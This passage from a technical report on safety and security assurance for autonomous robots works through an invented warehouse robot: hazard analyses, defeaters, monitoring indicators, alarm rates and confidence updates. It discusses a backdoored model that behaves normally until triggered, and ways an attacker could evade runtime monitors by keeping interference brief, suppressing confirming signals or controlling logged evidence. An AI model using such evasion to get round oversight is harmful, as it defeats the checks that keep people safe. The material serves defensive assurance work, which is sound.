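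In the invented warehouse, an attacker could keep placing objects in the robots' paths. The scanner has to trigger a stop each time, because it cannot distinguish a box from a leg. If each of 50 robots stops 30 times in a shift and needs 40 s to restart, the company loses almost 17 robot-hours per shift. Staff see 1,500 stops, perhaps none of which protected anyone. The manager may then shrink the protective zone or switch off the scanner to keep orders moving, in which case the attacker has got an authorised person to weaken or remove the safety function.

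No measurements show how often this happens after deliberate stops, but some drivers have bought devices to defeat their cars' attention checks, which suggests that people do remove protections they find annoying. Offering them a safer alternative helps. At 0.5 m/s, the hypothetical robot needs a zone of only 1.14 m, so the safety controller could allow a smaller zone as long as its own wheel sensor confirms the lower speed. Objects farther away would then no longer stop the robot. A temporary override could also expire at the end of the shift and require approval from someone outside the warehouse.

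The rule for restarting also matters. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in a traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. An attacker could therefore end normal operation by provoking a single switch. The paper's own design can switch back, which limits the disruption but is dangerous if the complex controller is still compromised. For the invented robot, an automatic restart is reasonable when a box has left the zone, but not after the model fails a check.

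### Choosing a degraded mode

When a team suspects an attack, it can choose between four responses, which rely on different signals.

| Response | What must still be trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Full stop | The stop signal, the brakes and the evidence that this is a safe place to stop |
| Reduced speed | The scanner, the wheel sensor and the brakes |
| Handover to a person | The person's view of the scene, their identity and the link to the machine |
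| Continued operation on trusted sensors | Those sensors, the controller that uses them and the evidence that the attack has not affected them |

A full stop is a sensible default in an open aisle because it usually needs the fewest signals. If someone has manipulated only the cameras, the robot can keep working at reduced speed with its arm folded. The arm has to stay folded because the scanner cannot protect a worker at shelf height.

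Handing control to a remote operator provides limited protection during an attack. If the operator needs 10 s to understand the situation, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 m in the meantime, so it would probably have to stop first. The operator may also receive the same false images as the model. If an attacker has stolen an operator's account, handover could give the attacker control of the robot. A worker standing beside the robot can see the scene directly, but needs local controls that work without the network.

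The invented robot could continue on trusted sensors by using its scanner, wheel sensors and fixed markers to drive to a parking bay under a simple program that does not involve the model. Engineers would have to build and verify that program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe fallback controller can be difficult to create, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its safety properties as holding over a defined operating envelope. A parking program verified only on dry, marked aisles would offer no guarantee in a wet loading bay.

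The team should make these choices before an attack, separately for each place and task. In an aisle, the invented robot could stop. In front of a fire exit, it could lower its tote and move clear at 0.3 m/s with the scanner active. Moving 2 m would take about 7 seconds.

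## Finding exposed assumptions before deployment

The invented robot's braking figure comes from tests with a full 15 kg load. Suppose the robot has no scale, and the fleet server looks up each tote's weight in the warehouse's stock database and sends it with the task. The safety case then also depends on the database weights being correct, but nobody has written that assumption down or asked who can edit the records.

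A reviewer who goes through a finished safety case claim by claim, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) did with their outline, can easily miss an assumption that no claim mentions. A hazard analysis is more likely to reveal it because the team examines the machine as well as the document.

### Questioning each data flow

Engineers have long used hazard and operability studies, or Hazops, to examine industrial plants. A team works through a diagram of the system and asks what would happen if each flow of material or data went wrong. Guide words such as "missing", "late" and "wrong value" keep the questions systematic. In a security-informed Hazop, security specialists join the safety engineers, and the team considers malicious causes as well as faults.

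For the weights that the invented robot receives, the team might record:

| Guide word | Fault or mistake | Deliberate act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Empty field in the database | Somebody deletes the weight | The robot assumes a default of 10 kg |
| Late | Busy network | Somebody delays the message | The arm has already raised the tote |
| Wrong value | Typing error | A packer overfills totes to save trips, or an intruder edits the record | The robot brakes too slowly |

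To see how serious the last row is, suppose the empty robot weighs 120 kg and its brakes always exert the same force. They slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² with 15 kg on board, so the force is 135 × 1.5 ≈ 203 N. With a 30 kg tote, the deceleration falls to 203/150 ≈ 1.35 m/s², and the protective zone would have to be 3.33 m deep. The designers set it at 3.2 m, which is too shallow for any tote heavier than about 22 kg.

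Faults and deliberate acts often need different protection. If the server rejected any weight above 15 kg, it would stop someone from typing 120 instead of 12 by mistake, but not an intruder from entering 12 for a tote that weighs 30 kg.

The work is tedious but manageable. If a robot has 40 data flows and the team applies six guide words to each, it has 240 questions to answer, which takes 40 hours of meetings at ten minutes per question.

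### The TIGARS golf cart

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a security-informed Hazop of a modified Yamaha golf cart. The cart was the test vehicle of TIGARS, a British-Japanese research project, and was intended as a taxi on private property. From a seven-step risk assessment process, the researchers applied only the fourth step, a preliminary analysis of the cart's architecture. Later steps involve working out specific attack scenarios and ranking them by the skill they require and the harm they could cause.

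They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one and practise on it. They kept the standard guide words and added malicious acts to the possible causes. They focused on three data flows to and from machine-learning components, such as the object detector.

In the row the researchers published, no image arrives from the camera. The cause could be a hardware failure or somebody tampering with the lens, and the hazard is an unnecessary safety stop. They recommended checking that the camera feed is live and that the image quality is good enough. The second check matters for tampering because a camera with a covered lens still sends a live feed. Neither check would catch a sharp, live image of a scene that somebody had manipulated.

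More generally, Bloomfield and colleagues found credible threats to the machine-learning components if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs, but did not establish how easy that would be. Components without machine learning were exposed too. For example, false data sent to the planner, which sets the target speed, could make the cart hit obstacles that its LiDAR had detected.

The cart's emergency stop was itself a source of danger. It activated whenever the adaptive cruise control failed, so the researchers listed stopping too often as a hazard. An attacker could also trigger the brake at a chosen moment, such as when the cart was in the middle of a junction. *Safety Graph* (2026) argues that models of attacks on physical systems generally omit this possibility, because they treat physical disruption as the end of an attack and leave out the new opportunities a safety response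 can give an attacker.

Laboratory tests in the same project showed that a single brake instruction might be enough to stop the cart, because it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The researchers proposed making the cart react only after several brake signals in a row, but this would delay genuine stops. If the invented robot's scanner swept its zone every 0.03 s, waiting for three sweeps instead of one would add 0.06 s to the reaction time, but the zone has room for only 0.042 s.

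The tests also cast doubt on one of the protections in the published row, a cross-check against the LiDAR. In the laboratory, the LiDAR sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or measured its distance poorly. The room was cramped and the researchers had scaled down the cart's distances, so the LiDAR might do better outdoors. But a team that lists a protection in its hazard analysis is assuming that the protection works, and someone has to test that assumption too.

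Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the cart was a research vehicle, not built to any automotive standard, and they expect commercial vehicles to have better security. The study therefore shows that the method can produce specific recommendations, but it does not show how exposed commercial vehicles are. No one measured how many problems the analysis missed. The researchers recommend reviewing the analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears.

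### Starting from unsafe control actions

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the commands that control a machine. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), it looks for unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, whereas traditional methods were meant to predict accidents caused by component failures.

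Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and ask when a control action would be unsafe. A stop command, for example, could be missing, come too late or last too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent them.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), an Amazon Robotics presentation, applies STPA to a warehouse robot that drives among workers at up to 2.0 m/s. It lists nine unsafe control actions, nine selected causes and eight safety requirements. In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the LiDAR's view for 67 milliseconds just as a worker steps into the hidden area, and no stop command follows. In another, a company runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20, and the delay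 grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. No component has failed, but the added delay means each robot travels another 32 cm at full speed.

None of the nine causes involves an attacker, but an attacker could easily produce one of them, in which radio interference destroys an emergency-stop command and the robot does not detect the loss. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and that the sender repeat an unacknowledged command up to three times. This should work against a brief burst of interference, but somebody who deliberately jams the link can block every copy, so the requirement that all safety commands arrive within 50 milliseconds would not be met. The presentation also describes the acknowledgements as a security measure, but they can provide security only if the robot and the sender can verify each other's messages.

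The presentation's traceability table also fails to link the lost emergency stop to the hazard of a robot touching a worker. It links it only to the hazard of a robot being in a restricted zone or unable to move, so a reviewer who started from the worker-contact hazard would not find the scenario. The project is still in development and its pilot of ten robots has not yet been scheduled, so its performance figures are targets rather than results.

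STPA-Sec extends the method to security. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces it to a study by Young and Leveson, who treated security as another property of the whole system. In the Amazon example, analysts would keep "stop command missing" as the unsafe action and add jamming and forged acknowledgements to its causes. In a later method by Pereira and colleagues, analysts also look for conflicts between safety and security measures, such as the authentication check that made the invented robot's zone too shallow.

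### What each method tends to miss

A Hazop team can only question the flows on its diagram, so if the diagram omits the technician's laptop, the team won't ask what happens when the laptop sends a wrong value. The team also usually considers one deviation at a time, so it may overlook an attack that blinds two sensors together. Delays that appear only when 50 robots share a network are hard to find from a diagram of one robot.

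STPA is better suited to problems that involve the whole fleet, but analysts can overlook anything that does not look like a controller. The stock database in the invented warehouse controls nothing, so analysts might leave it off the diagram. Even when the team knows that a missing stop command is dangerous, they still have to work out how an intruder could reach the link.

These weaknesses are inferred from how the methods work rather than from a measured comparison. The TIGARS researchers left the differences between STPA-Sec and security-informed Hazops for later work. *HVA_CPS proposal* compares existing methods with its own requirements for a rigorous analysis and finds that none fully meets them. It describes a process that first identifies hazardous scenarios and then searches for ways an attacker could cause them.

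A team with limited time could start with STPA, which would identify "the robot drives off with an overweight tote" as an unsafe action. The team could then use a Hazop to examine every flow that influences the decision to drive off, including the weight from the database.

### From a finding to a defeater

A finding has no effect on the safety case until somebody attaches it to the claim or evidence it weakens. For the database, the defeater could read: "The robot stops before it touches anyone, unless a tote weighs more than 22 kg." It belongs next to the braking tests, whose results are still accurate but do not cover a tote that heavy.

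*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pattern for building a safety case from the parts of an STPA, so that engineers can trace each claim back to the analysis. If the warehouse later replaced its database, they could look up which claims depended on the old one. Most teams already have a safety case, and *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, 2023) shows how to analyse an existing case to find where it needs additions or changes to account for malicious intent.

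The 2025 taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues can serve as a checklist of seven categories of defeaters: logical fallacies, changes in context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, adversarial acts and uncertainty. The adversarial category has only one subtype, malicious intent, illustrated by someone jamming a drone's radio link. This can prompt a team to consider attackers but offers little help in finding attacks. Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on one safety case, for a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies for later.

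In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed "defeater cards", which record each defeater under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. They derived 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers. They filled in one card for a drone and one for a molecular program, a set of molecules designed to carry out a computation, and published twelve more. These examples show that the format can be applied to very different systems, but nobody has yet tested whether reviewers who use the cards find more problems. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many minor doubts and omits the serious ones to make its safety case look robust.

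Reviewers may also disagree about which doubts are worth recording. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely two safety experts agreed when rating 171 defeaters written by a language model. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, depending on the system and the part of the defeater being rated. In the lowest case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 explanations of why a defeater mattered, or 56%, when chance would have produced 57%. No expert should therefore be able to dismiss an entry alone.

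#### Generated attack scenarios

Software can do part of the search. *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) combines STPA-Sec with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that includes spoofing and tampering, and with formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of the system. The method identifies attack sequences that lead to a safety violation and the path each would take through the system. It then generates fragments of a safety case that show whether the risk during an attack is acceptable and whether the security controls are adequate.

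They illustrate the method with a railway traffic control system. Castiglione had applied a related method to railways, a power grid and avionics in his 2024 thesis, *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems*. He notes that sophisticated attacks often use commands that look legitimate. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with any single command, which makes a systematic search attractive. But worked examples do not show that the software finds attacks an experienced team would miss. The software also cannot find a path through a component missing from the model, so a generated argument needs the same review as one written by hand.

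### One register entry in full

The assurance team can collect its findings in an assumption register, with one entry for each assumption. This is the entry for the invented robot's loads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No tote on a moving robot weighs more than 15 kg |
| How it could become false | A packer overfills a tote, an intruder edits the database, or somebody mistypes a weight |
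| Claim affected | The robot stops before it touches anyone in front of it |
| Observable sign | The tote pulls harder on the gripper than a 15 kg tote would |
| Detector | A force sensor in the robot's wrist, connected to the scanner's safety controller |
| Response | The wheels stay locked, the arm puts the tote down, and a worker checks it |
| Owner | The warehouse safety manager |

The detector measures the weight directly, so editing the database cannot change its reading. It does not need to be very precise. If the sensor is accurate to within 1 kg and the controller rejects readings above 16 kg, the heaviest tote that could get through is 17 kg, well below the 22 kg at which the zone becomes too shallow.

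If the robot weighs the tote after lifting it only 2 cm off the shelf, it can safely put the tote back down if it is overweight. Putting it down could be dangerous if the tote is already above a worker's head. The robot should also weigh its load again each time it drives off, because a packer might add items while the robot waits at a bench.

The force sensor adds the assumption that nobody has changed its calibration. That assumption needs its own entry, but it may be easier to defend because many people can edit the stock database, whereas only a few technicians should be able to recalibrate the sensor. A daily check with a known 15 kg weight would also reveal a change.

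The "who" section of a defeater card covers the expertise of the people who identified or reviewed the defeater, but the card has no field for an owner who has to act on it. In the register, the owner should be one person with the authority to take robots out of service. That person also reopens the entry when the warehouse buys larger totes, somebody replaces the sensor, or operational data make the assumption less credible.

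### What an attack test can support

To test this entry, the team could put 30 kg of sandbags in a tote, record its weight as 12 kg, and send the robot to fetch it in a closed aisle. If the robot drives off, that single result refutes the claim that the detector stops every overweight tote. It does not show that an outsider could falsify the weight, because the team gave itself access to the database.

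Suppose instead that the robot refuses the tote 20 times in a row. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 would fail. An insider who made 100 such attempts would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. More trials would reduce the uncertainty about this method of attack, but not about others, such as recalibrating the sensor or supporting the tote from below while the robot weighs it.

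Two of the logical fallacies in the 2025 taxonomy apply when test attacks fail. Concluding that no attack works because nobody has found one is "arguing from ignorance". Assuming that attackers with more time, better equipment or inside help would also fail is "hasty inductive generalization". In the road-sign tests described earlier, a team that tried only the method with the best published success rate would have missed the one vulnerable car.

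A failed attack is useful evidence if the team reports what the attackers knew, what access, time and equipment they had, and which versions and settings they tested. The team could then write in the safety case that two engineers with full access to the database tried for five days to make a robot running software version 4.2 drive off with 30 kg, and failed. Like any test result, this would not automatically apply to version 4.3.

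## Detecting a broken assumption in operation

An attack test covers one version of the robot on the days of the test. To learn whether an assumption still holds six months later, an assurance team has to collect measurements from the robots in operation and decide beforehand how each reading will affect the safety case.

Suppose the wheel sensor on the hypothetical warehouse robot registers 2.0 m/s. In the terms of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, this reading rebuts the assumption that the robot drives no faster than 1.5 m/s, but only undercuts the claim that the robot stops before it touches anyone. That claim has lost some of its support but may still be true.

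The team therefore needs a status between "supported" and "false". This report calls a claim suspended when nobody may rely on it until somebody has settled the doubt. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses green for very high confidence in a claim, orange for uncertainty and red for very low confidence. Monitoring data determine the colour of the evidence, and simple rules pass the colours up to the parent claims. Under the strict rule, one red sub-claim turns its parent red, but under the permissive rule, a single green sub-claim prevents this. Only the strict rule makes sense if the parent needs all its sub-claims. The permissive rule is reasonable if the green sub-claim could support the parent alone and an attacker could not have faked the data behind it.

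### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking their safety cases with safety performance indicators. An indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and the result supports or falsifies a particular claim. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that a measurement alone is not enough. For example, whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle operates. The standard's publisher, Underwriters Laboratories, says UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria, so developers have to derive the thresholds from their own safety cases.

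Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator is still within the threshold. For example, the invented robot's speed indicator would stay normal if somebody weakened the brakes.

Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for instance by counting unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and the earlier safety target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour shows why. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would be allowed about 0.9 such events a year, so a single event could be within the target or the start of a trend. Koopman and Kane note that only the fleet's history can show which it is. TRL, a British transport research organisation,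 also recommends combining the two, partly because leading indicators produce much more data.

An assumption that somebody has merely written down can be false for months before anyone notices. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what a team has to specify in order to monitor one:

- the assumption itself
- the signal, and how often it is updated
- the threshold
- the response and its deadline
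- the person or body that confirms or resolves the event

The register entry for overweight totes and the rule that the robot weighs its load each time it drives off together cover all of this except a deadline. The deadline could be set by keeping the wheels locked until the controller has accepted the reading.

### Signs of the four security conditions

For the invented robot, the team might monitor these signs:

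| Security condition | Assumption | Observable sign | Common innocent explanation | Claim to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated perception | The sensors report the world within known error | Two sensors disagree about whether a person is present | Poor light or a reflective surface | The robot detects people at shelf height |
| Unauthorised change | The installed software and model are the assessed ones | The attestation does not match the assessed list | An approved update that nobody added to the list | Every claim that relies on tests of the changed software or model |
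| Excess autonomy | The robot keeps to its assessed tasks, limits and supervision | More entries to the packing area than approvals | A door sensor that counts some entries twice | An operator checks every entry to the packing area |
| Compromised command path | Commands are genuine and arrive in time | The robot accepts a command that the console has no record of sending | A gap in the console's log | The robot obeys only the operator and the fleet server |

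The last column determines how much of the robot's work has to change. If the robot is running a different model from the one assessed, every claim based on tests of the model is suspended. The scanner can still protect people in the aisle if its controller runs separate software and passes its own check. A single attack can produce signs in several rows. In the Jeep takeover, altered firmware sent forged commands, so the claims in both rows would have been in doubt.

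Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lowering the speed, through closing off some areas, to grounding the whole fleet.

### The dwell-time budget

The earlier example allowed the robot to spend a share of at most q = 10⁻⁵ of its time in a compromised state. If compromises occur at a rate f and last D on average, then q ≈ fD, so D can be at most q/f. For one compromise per machine in ten years, or 87,600 hours, this gives

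D ≤ 10⁻⁵ × 87,600 h = 0.876 h ≈ 53 minutes.

That time has to cover everything from the start of the compromise to its containment, including the wait for the next check, any human decision and the response. If ordinary faults use up half the safety target, only 26 minutes remain.

| Compromises per machine | Average dwell time allowed |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5 minutes |
| One in 10 years | 53 minutes |
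| One in 100 years | 8.8 hours |

The rate of one compromise in ten years is an assumption. A team that cannot defend any rate can calculate the highest rate at which its checks would still meet the limit. If it compares each robot with its assessed state once a day, a compromise lasts about 12 hours on average before the next comparison. That meets the limit only if each robot is compromised no more than once in about 137 years, a rate few teams would want to defend.

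The budget also assumes that compromises are spread out over time. Suppose one malicious update reaches all 1,000 robots at once and remains for 53 minutes. At one hazardous event per 100 compromised hours, as in the earlier example, the company should expect about nine hazardous events in that time. If this happened only once in ten years and nothing else went wrong, the fleet would still just meet its target. Anything that can reach every robot at once therefore needs a much shorter limit, or a procedure for updating a few robots first.

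### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these robots around the clock, and each raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Across the fleet, that is one false alarm an hour, or 8,760 a year. With one compromise per robot in ten years, there are also 100 real compromises a year. Even if the detector catches all of them, the share of alarms that are real is only

100 / (100 + 8,760) ≈ 1/89.

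The detector isn't a bad one, since each robot raises a false alarm only about nine times a year. Compromises are simply much rarer.

How much this matters depends on whether a person has to act before the robot does. If the robot stops by itself and each false alarm keeps it idle for 20 minutes, the fleet loses 2,920 of its 8.76 million operating hours a year, or 0.03%, which is a small loss where stopping is safe. But suppose one person has to investigate each alarm before anything happens, and each investigation takes 50 minutes. If the alarms arrive at random, each one waits about two hours on average before the person starts on it. The dwell-time budget would run out long before then.

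*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways monitoring can fail. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators of how well the other indicators work. One of them detects overload by checking whether a violation recurs before analysts have finished with its previous occurrence.

#### Adding a second sign

The company could choose to act only when a second sign confirms the first. Suppose the second sign appears in 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. That leaves 90 real alarms and about 88 false ones a year, so about half the remaining alarms are real.

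The figure of 1% holds only if whatever caused the first false sign makes the second no more likely. Dust in the air, for example, might disturb both the cameras and the scanner. If 1 false alarm in 10 has a cause that produces both signs, all 876 of those remain, along with 79 of the others, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is real. The company can check this by counting in its records how often the second sign appeared in past false alarms.

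An attacker can break the assumption deliberately. Someone who can suppress the second sign makes every real alarm look false, which leaves the company worse off than with the first sign alone. Someone who controls both signs can hide the compromise completely, or produce both signs on healthy robots until the staff stop responding. The two signs should therefore come from different sensors and computers, and no single account should be able to change both.

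Even without such an attacker, requiring the second sign causes the company to dismiss ten real compromises a year. If the other 90 ended instantly, the average would stay within budget only if these ten lasted no more than 8.8 hours each. It is safer for the company to use the second sign to decide how strongly to respond than to decide whether to respond. The robot could slow down and fold its arm when there is one sign, and stop and call someone when there are both.

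### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed safety cases that engineers update throughout a system's life, using an example from aviation. Part of the argument then depends on operating data, so the argument's status can change after approval. *ACCESS* (2024) applies the idea to an underwater vehicle, with software evaluating evidence about sensor faults while the vehicle is running. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines the idea with safety cases built from separate modules, which should make it easier to re-evaluate one part without reopening the rest.

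A lack of accidents can be misleading, as Denney and Pai (2024) explain in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Operators may relax one protection after another to improve performance, and as long as nothing goes wrong, nobody notices the increased risk. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift". In their example, an aircraft taxis using a camera and a neural network. Allowing it to stray further from the centre line might get it off the runway sooner, but it would then enter states that the safety case had excluded.

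The 2023 presentation gives a rule for updating such estimates. If engineers have seen an event in m of N missions, they expect about k × m/N events in the next k missions. Suppose they saw 2 events in 1,000 missions and so expect 1 in the next 500. If 4 occur instead, the new estimate is 6 in 1,500, twice the old one. If the resulting accident risk is still below the target, they can strengthen the protections or accept the higher risk. If it is above the target, they should stop operating the system.

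This works well for drift, which Denney and Pai distinguish from deliberate subversion. An attacker could exploit the rule, because engineers tolerate more events as the estimate rises. After the update, they would expect 2 events in 500 missions and might not investigate a second one. The fixed safety target limits this, but only if the engineers can see how each event affects the overall risk.

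### An update with subjective logic

According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated and do not quantify confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do quantify it. Like Nigam and colleagues, they use belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1. After r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it,

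b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Their example is a model that detects traffic cones in simulated highway construction zones. In design-time tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give b = 0.9558, d = 0.0434 and u = 0.0008. The researchers then add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data, but the calculation below leaves out this added uncertainty.

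During operation, a camera frame counts as a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The software evaluates ten frames at a time. If one of the ten is a violation, belief is 9/12 = 0.75, disbelief is 1/12 ≈ 0.083 and uncertainty is 2/12 ≈ 0.167.

The software first adds these ten observations to the earlier ones. The totals are then 2,343 for and 107 against, which gives a belief of 0.9555. It then applies a penalty from earlier work by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), which moves a share of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation. If that share is exactly 0.083, belief falls to 0.9555 × (1 − 0.083) ≈ 0.876.

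| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the design-time tests | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| Then ten frames without a violation | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| Or ten frames with one violation | 0.876 | 0.123 | 0.0008 |

Counting the observations alone would have reduced belief by only 0.0002, too little to notice. With the penalty, recovering from the single violation takes about 440 groups of ten clean frames. The researchers chose this imbalance on purpose because they wanted a prompt reaction to violations more than an exact statistical update.

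Herd, Heinemann and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only in simulation, where the software has a record of every cone's position and can count the misses. The invented robot has no such record of the people around it, so it would need a second sensor or planted test objects to reveal a miss. The method also assumes that the groups of frames are independent, but successive frames look much alike, so the formula overstates the evidence from a long run without misses. They leave that problem to future work.

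#### An attacker who waits

Suppose the invented robot's model has a backdoor, and its trigger has not yet appeared. By Bayes' rule, a period without violations changes the odds of a backdoor by the factor

P(no violations | backdoor) / P(no violations | no backdoor).

A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, so the factor is about 1 and the odds stay the same however long the robot runs. But the calculated belief keeps growing, and at ten frames per second, one day without violations would raise it from 0.956 to 0.9999.

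Statistics from benign operation are therefore not evidence that no attacker is waiting. The figure of 0.9999 may be fair for the claim that the model works in ordinary scenes, apart from the problem of similar frames, but it does not measure the chance of tampering. The safety case should treat the absence of tampering as a separate claim, and only checks that could reveal an attacker should raise belief in it. Attestation is one such check, although it would miss a backdoor planted before the assessment. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest letting uncertainty grow when no fresh evidence arrives, which suits this claim well because last month's attestation is only weak evidence that the system is free of tampering today.

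They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. That is sensible for a passing shadow, but an attacker who knows the waiting period can keep each interference shorter than that. The team should therefore not apply a waiting period to signs that rarely have an innocent cause, such as a command that nobody sent.

### Keeping the evidence out of reach

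Ratiu and colleagues looked for reasons to doubt their own argument for using indicators, but they did not challenge the claim that the data collection is dependable because they considered it less uncertain than the other claims. That is reasonable for accidental faults. If an attacker is in the system, however, this claim should be one of the first to challenge, because an attacker who controls the data can determine the status of every claim that depends on them.

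The invented robot's indicators should therefore come from independent sources, such as the safety controller and the door sensors, and go to a monitoring computer that the fleet server's accounts cannot log in to.

Logs on the robot need protection too. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If the robot sends the latest hash to the monitoring computer once a minute, an intruder who later rewrites an hour-old entry also changes every hash after it, and these no longer match the copies on the monitoring computer. Only entries from the last minute or so can be changed without detection. However, the chain does not show whether an entry was accurate when it was written, so an intruder who controls the logging software can still record a speed of 1.5 m/s while the robot drives at 2.0 m/s.

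An intruder might also block the reports. Denney and colleagues give an example rule that accepts evidence only if the monitored signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. With one report a minute, this rule would suspend the claim about a minute after a link was blocked, but it would also suspend the claim whenever a single report was lost by accident. If each report had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about 1,440 false suspensions a day. If the team instead suspended the claim only after three missing reports in a row, detecting a blocked link would take about three minutes, and accidental losses would cause only about one false suspension every two years. Real network failures last longer and affect many robots at once, so the true number would be higher.

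UL 4600 also requires developers to record which product version the indicator data came from. Without that record, a year of good data from an old model could appear to support a claim about its replacement.

### Who may restore a suspended claim

An alarm is a new defeater, so somebody has to show that it had an ordinary cause, repair the problem, or accept the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that teams have a quick way to investigate doubts that arise after deployment, starting with the most significant.

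A shift manager with a backlog has a strong reason to call an alarm false. Bloomfield and colleagues list separation of duties and least privilege among the security controls relevant to the claim that a device is correctly configured, and both also suit decisions to restore a claim. The person who restores a claim should not be responsible for the robot's output, and should not have made the change that set off the alarm. The robot should not be able to restore its own claims either. With the subjective-logic method, belief would recover from one violation after about seven minutes of clean frames at ten per second, which might be acceptable after a passing shadow but not after suspected tampering.

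The evidence needed depends on which sign of a broken assumption appeared. After a failed attestation, staff could reinstall the assessed version and attest it again, but they would still have to find out how the other version got there. If the door sensor counted 12 unapproved entries, somebody should account for all 12. Failing to find a cause does not show that the cause was ordinary. Ratiu and colleagues propose a separate indicator for unexplained violations, which they regard as a reason to improve the system's diagnostics.

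Requiring two people for every restoration would take 5,840 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs, if both people spent 20 minutes on each of the 8,760 false alarms. The company could instead let one person restore a claim after a single sign, provided that a check from outside the robot also passes, and require two people only when both signs are present. Both signs appear together about 178 times a year, or roughly every two days.

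Reviewers should record each decision. The criteria that Gohar and colleagues compiled for defeater cards include the remaining risk, the events that would reopen the question, and the arguments that reviewers rejected. If the same alarm returns, the next reviewer can see from the rejected arguments that a colleague suspected tampering and why others disagreed.

It also helps to have somebody outside the operation review these records. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor under UL 4600 may be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. An outside assessor can't approve restarts overnight, but could examine a sample of them every few months. If staff had closed 40 alarms as "dust on the lens" and the maintenance log showed only five cleanings, the other 35 would need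 another look.

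## When certification stops covering the machine

A valid certificate does not by itself establish that a suspended robot can return to work. The certificate covers something specific, such as a design or a way of working, and the suspended claim may concern something else.

### What a certificate attests

Certificates for the invented warehouse robot might cover any of these:

| Subject | Example | Security condition that takes the robot outside the certificate |
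|---|---|---|
| A design | An inspector examined a sample robot | An unauthorised change to that robot |
| A software version | An assessor approved release 4.2 | An unauthorised change to the firmware or model |
| A process | An auditor reviewed how the manufacturer handles security risks | None, though a compromise may show that the process failed |
| A use | The approval is for totes of up to 15 kg in marked aisles | Excess autonomy |

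Manipulated perception and compromised command paths do not appear in the last column. If somebody hides a worker from the robot's cameras, the robot becomes dangerous, but its certificates remain accurate because it is still the certified design, running the certified version in a certified aisle. At most, the attack shows that the assessor should have refused one of the certificates.

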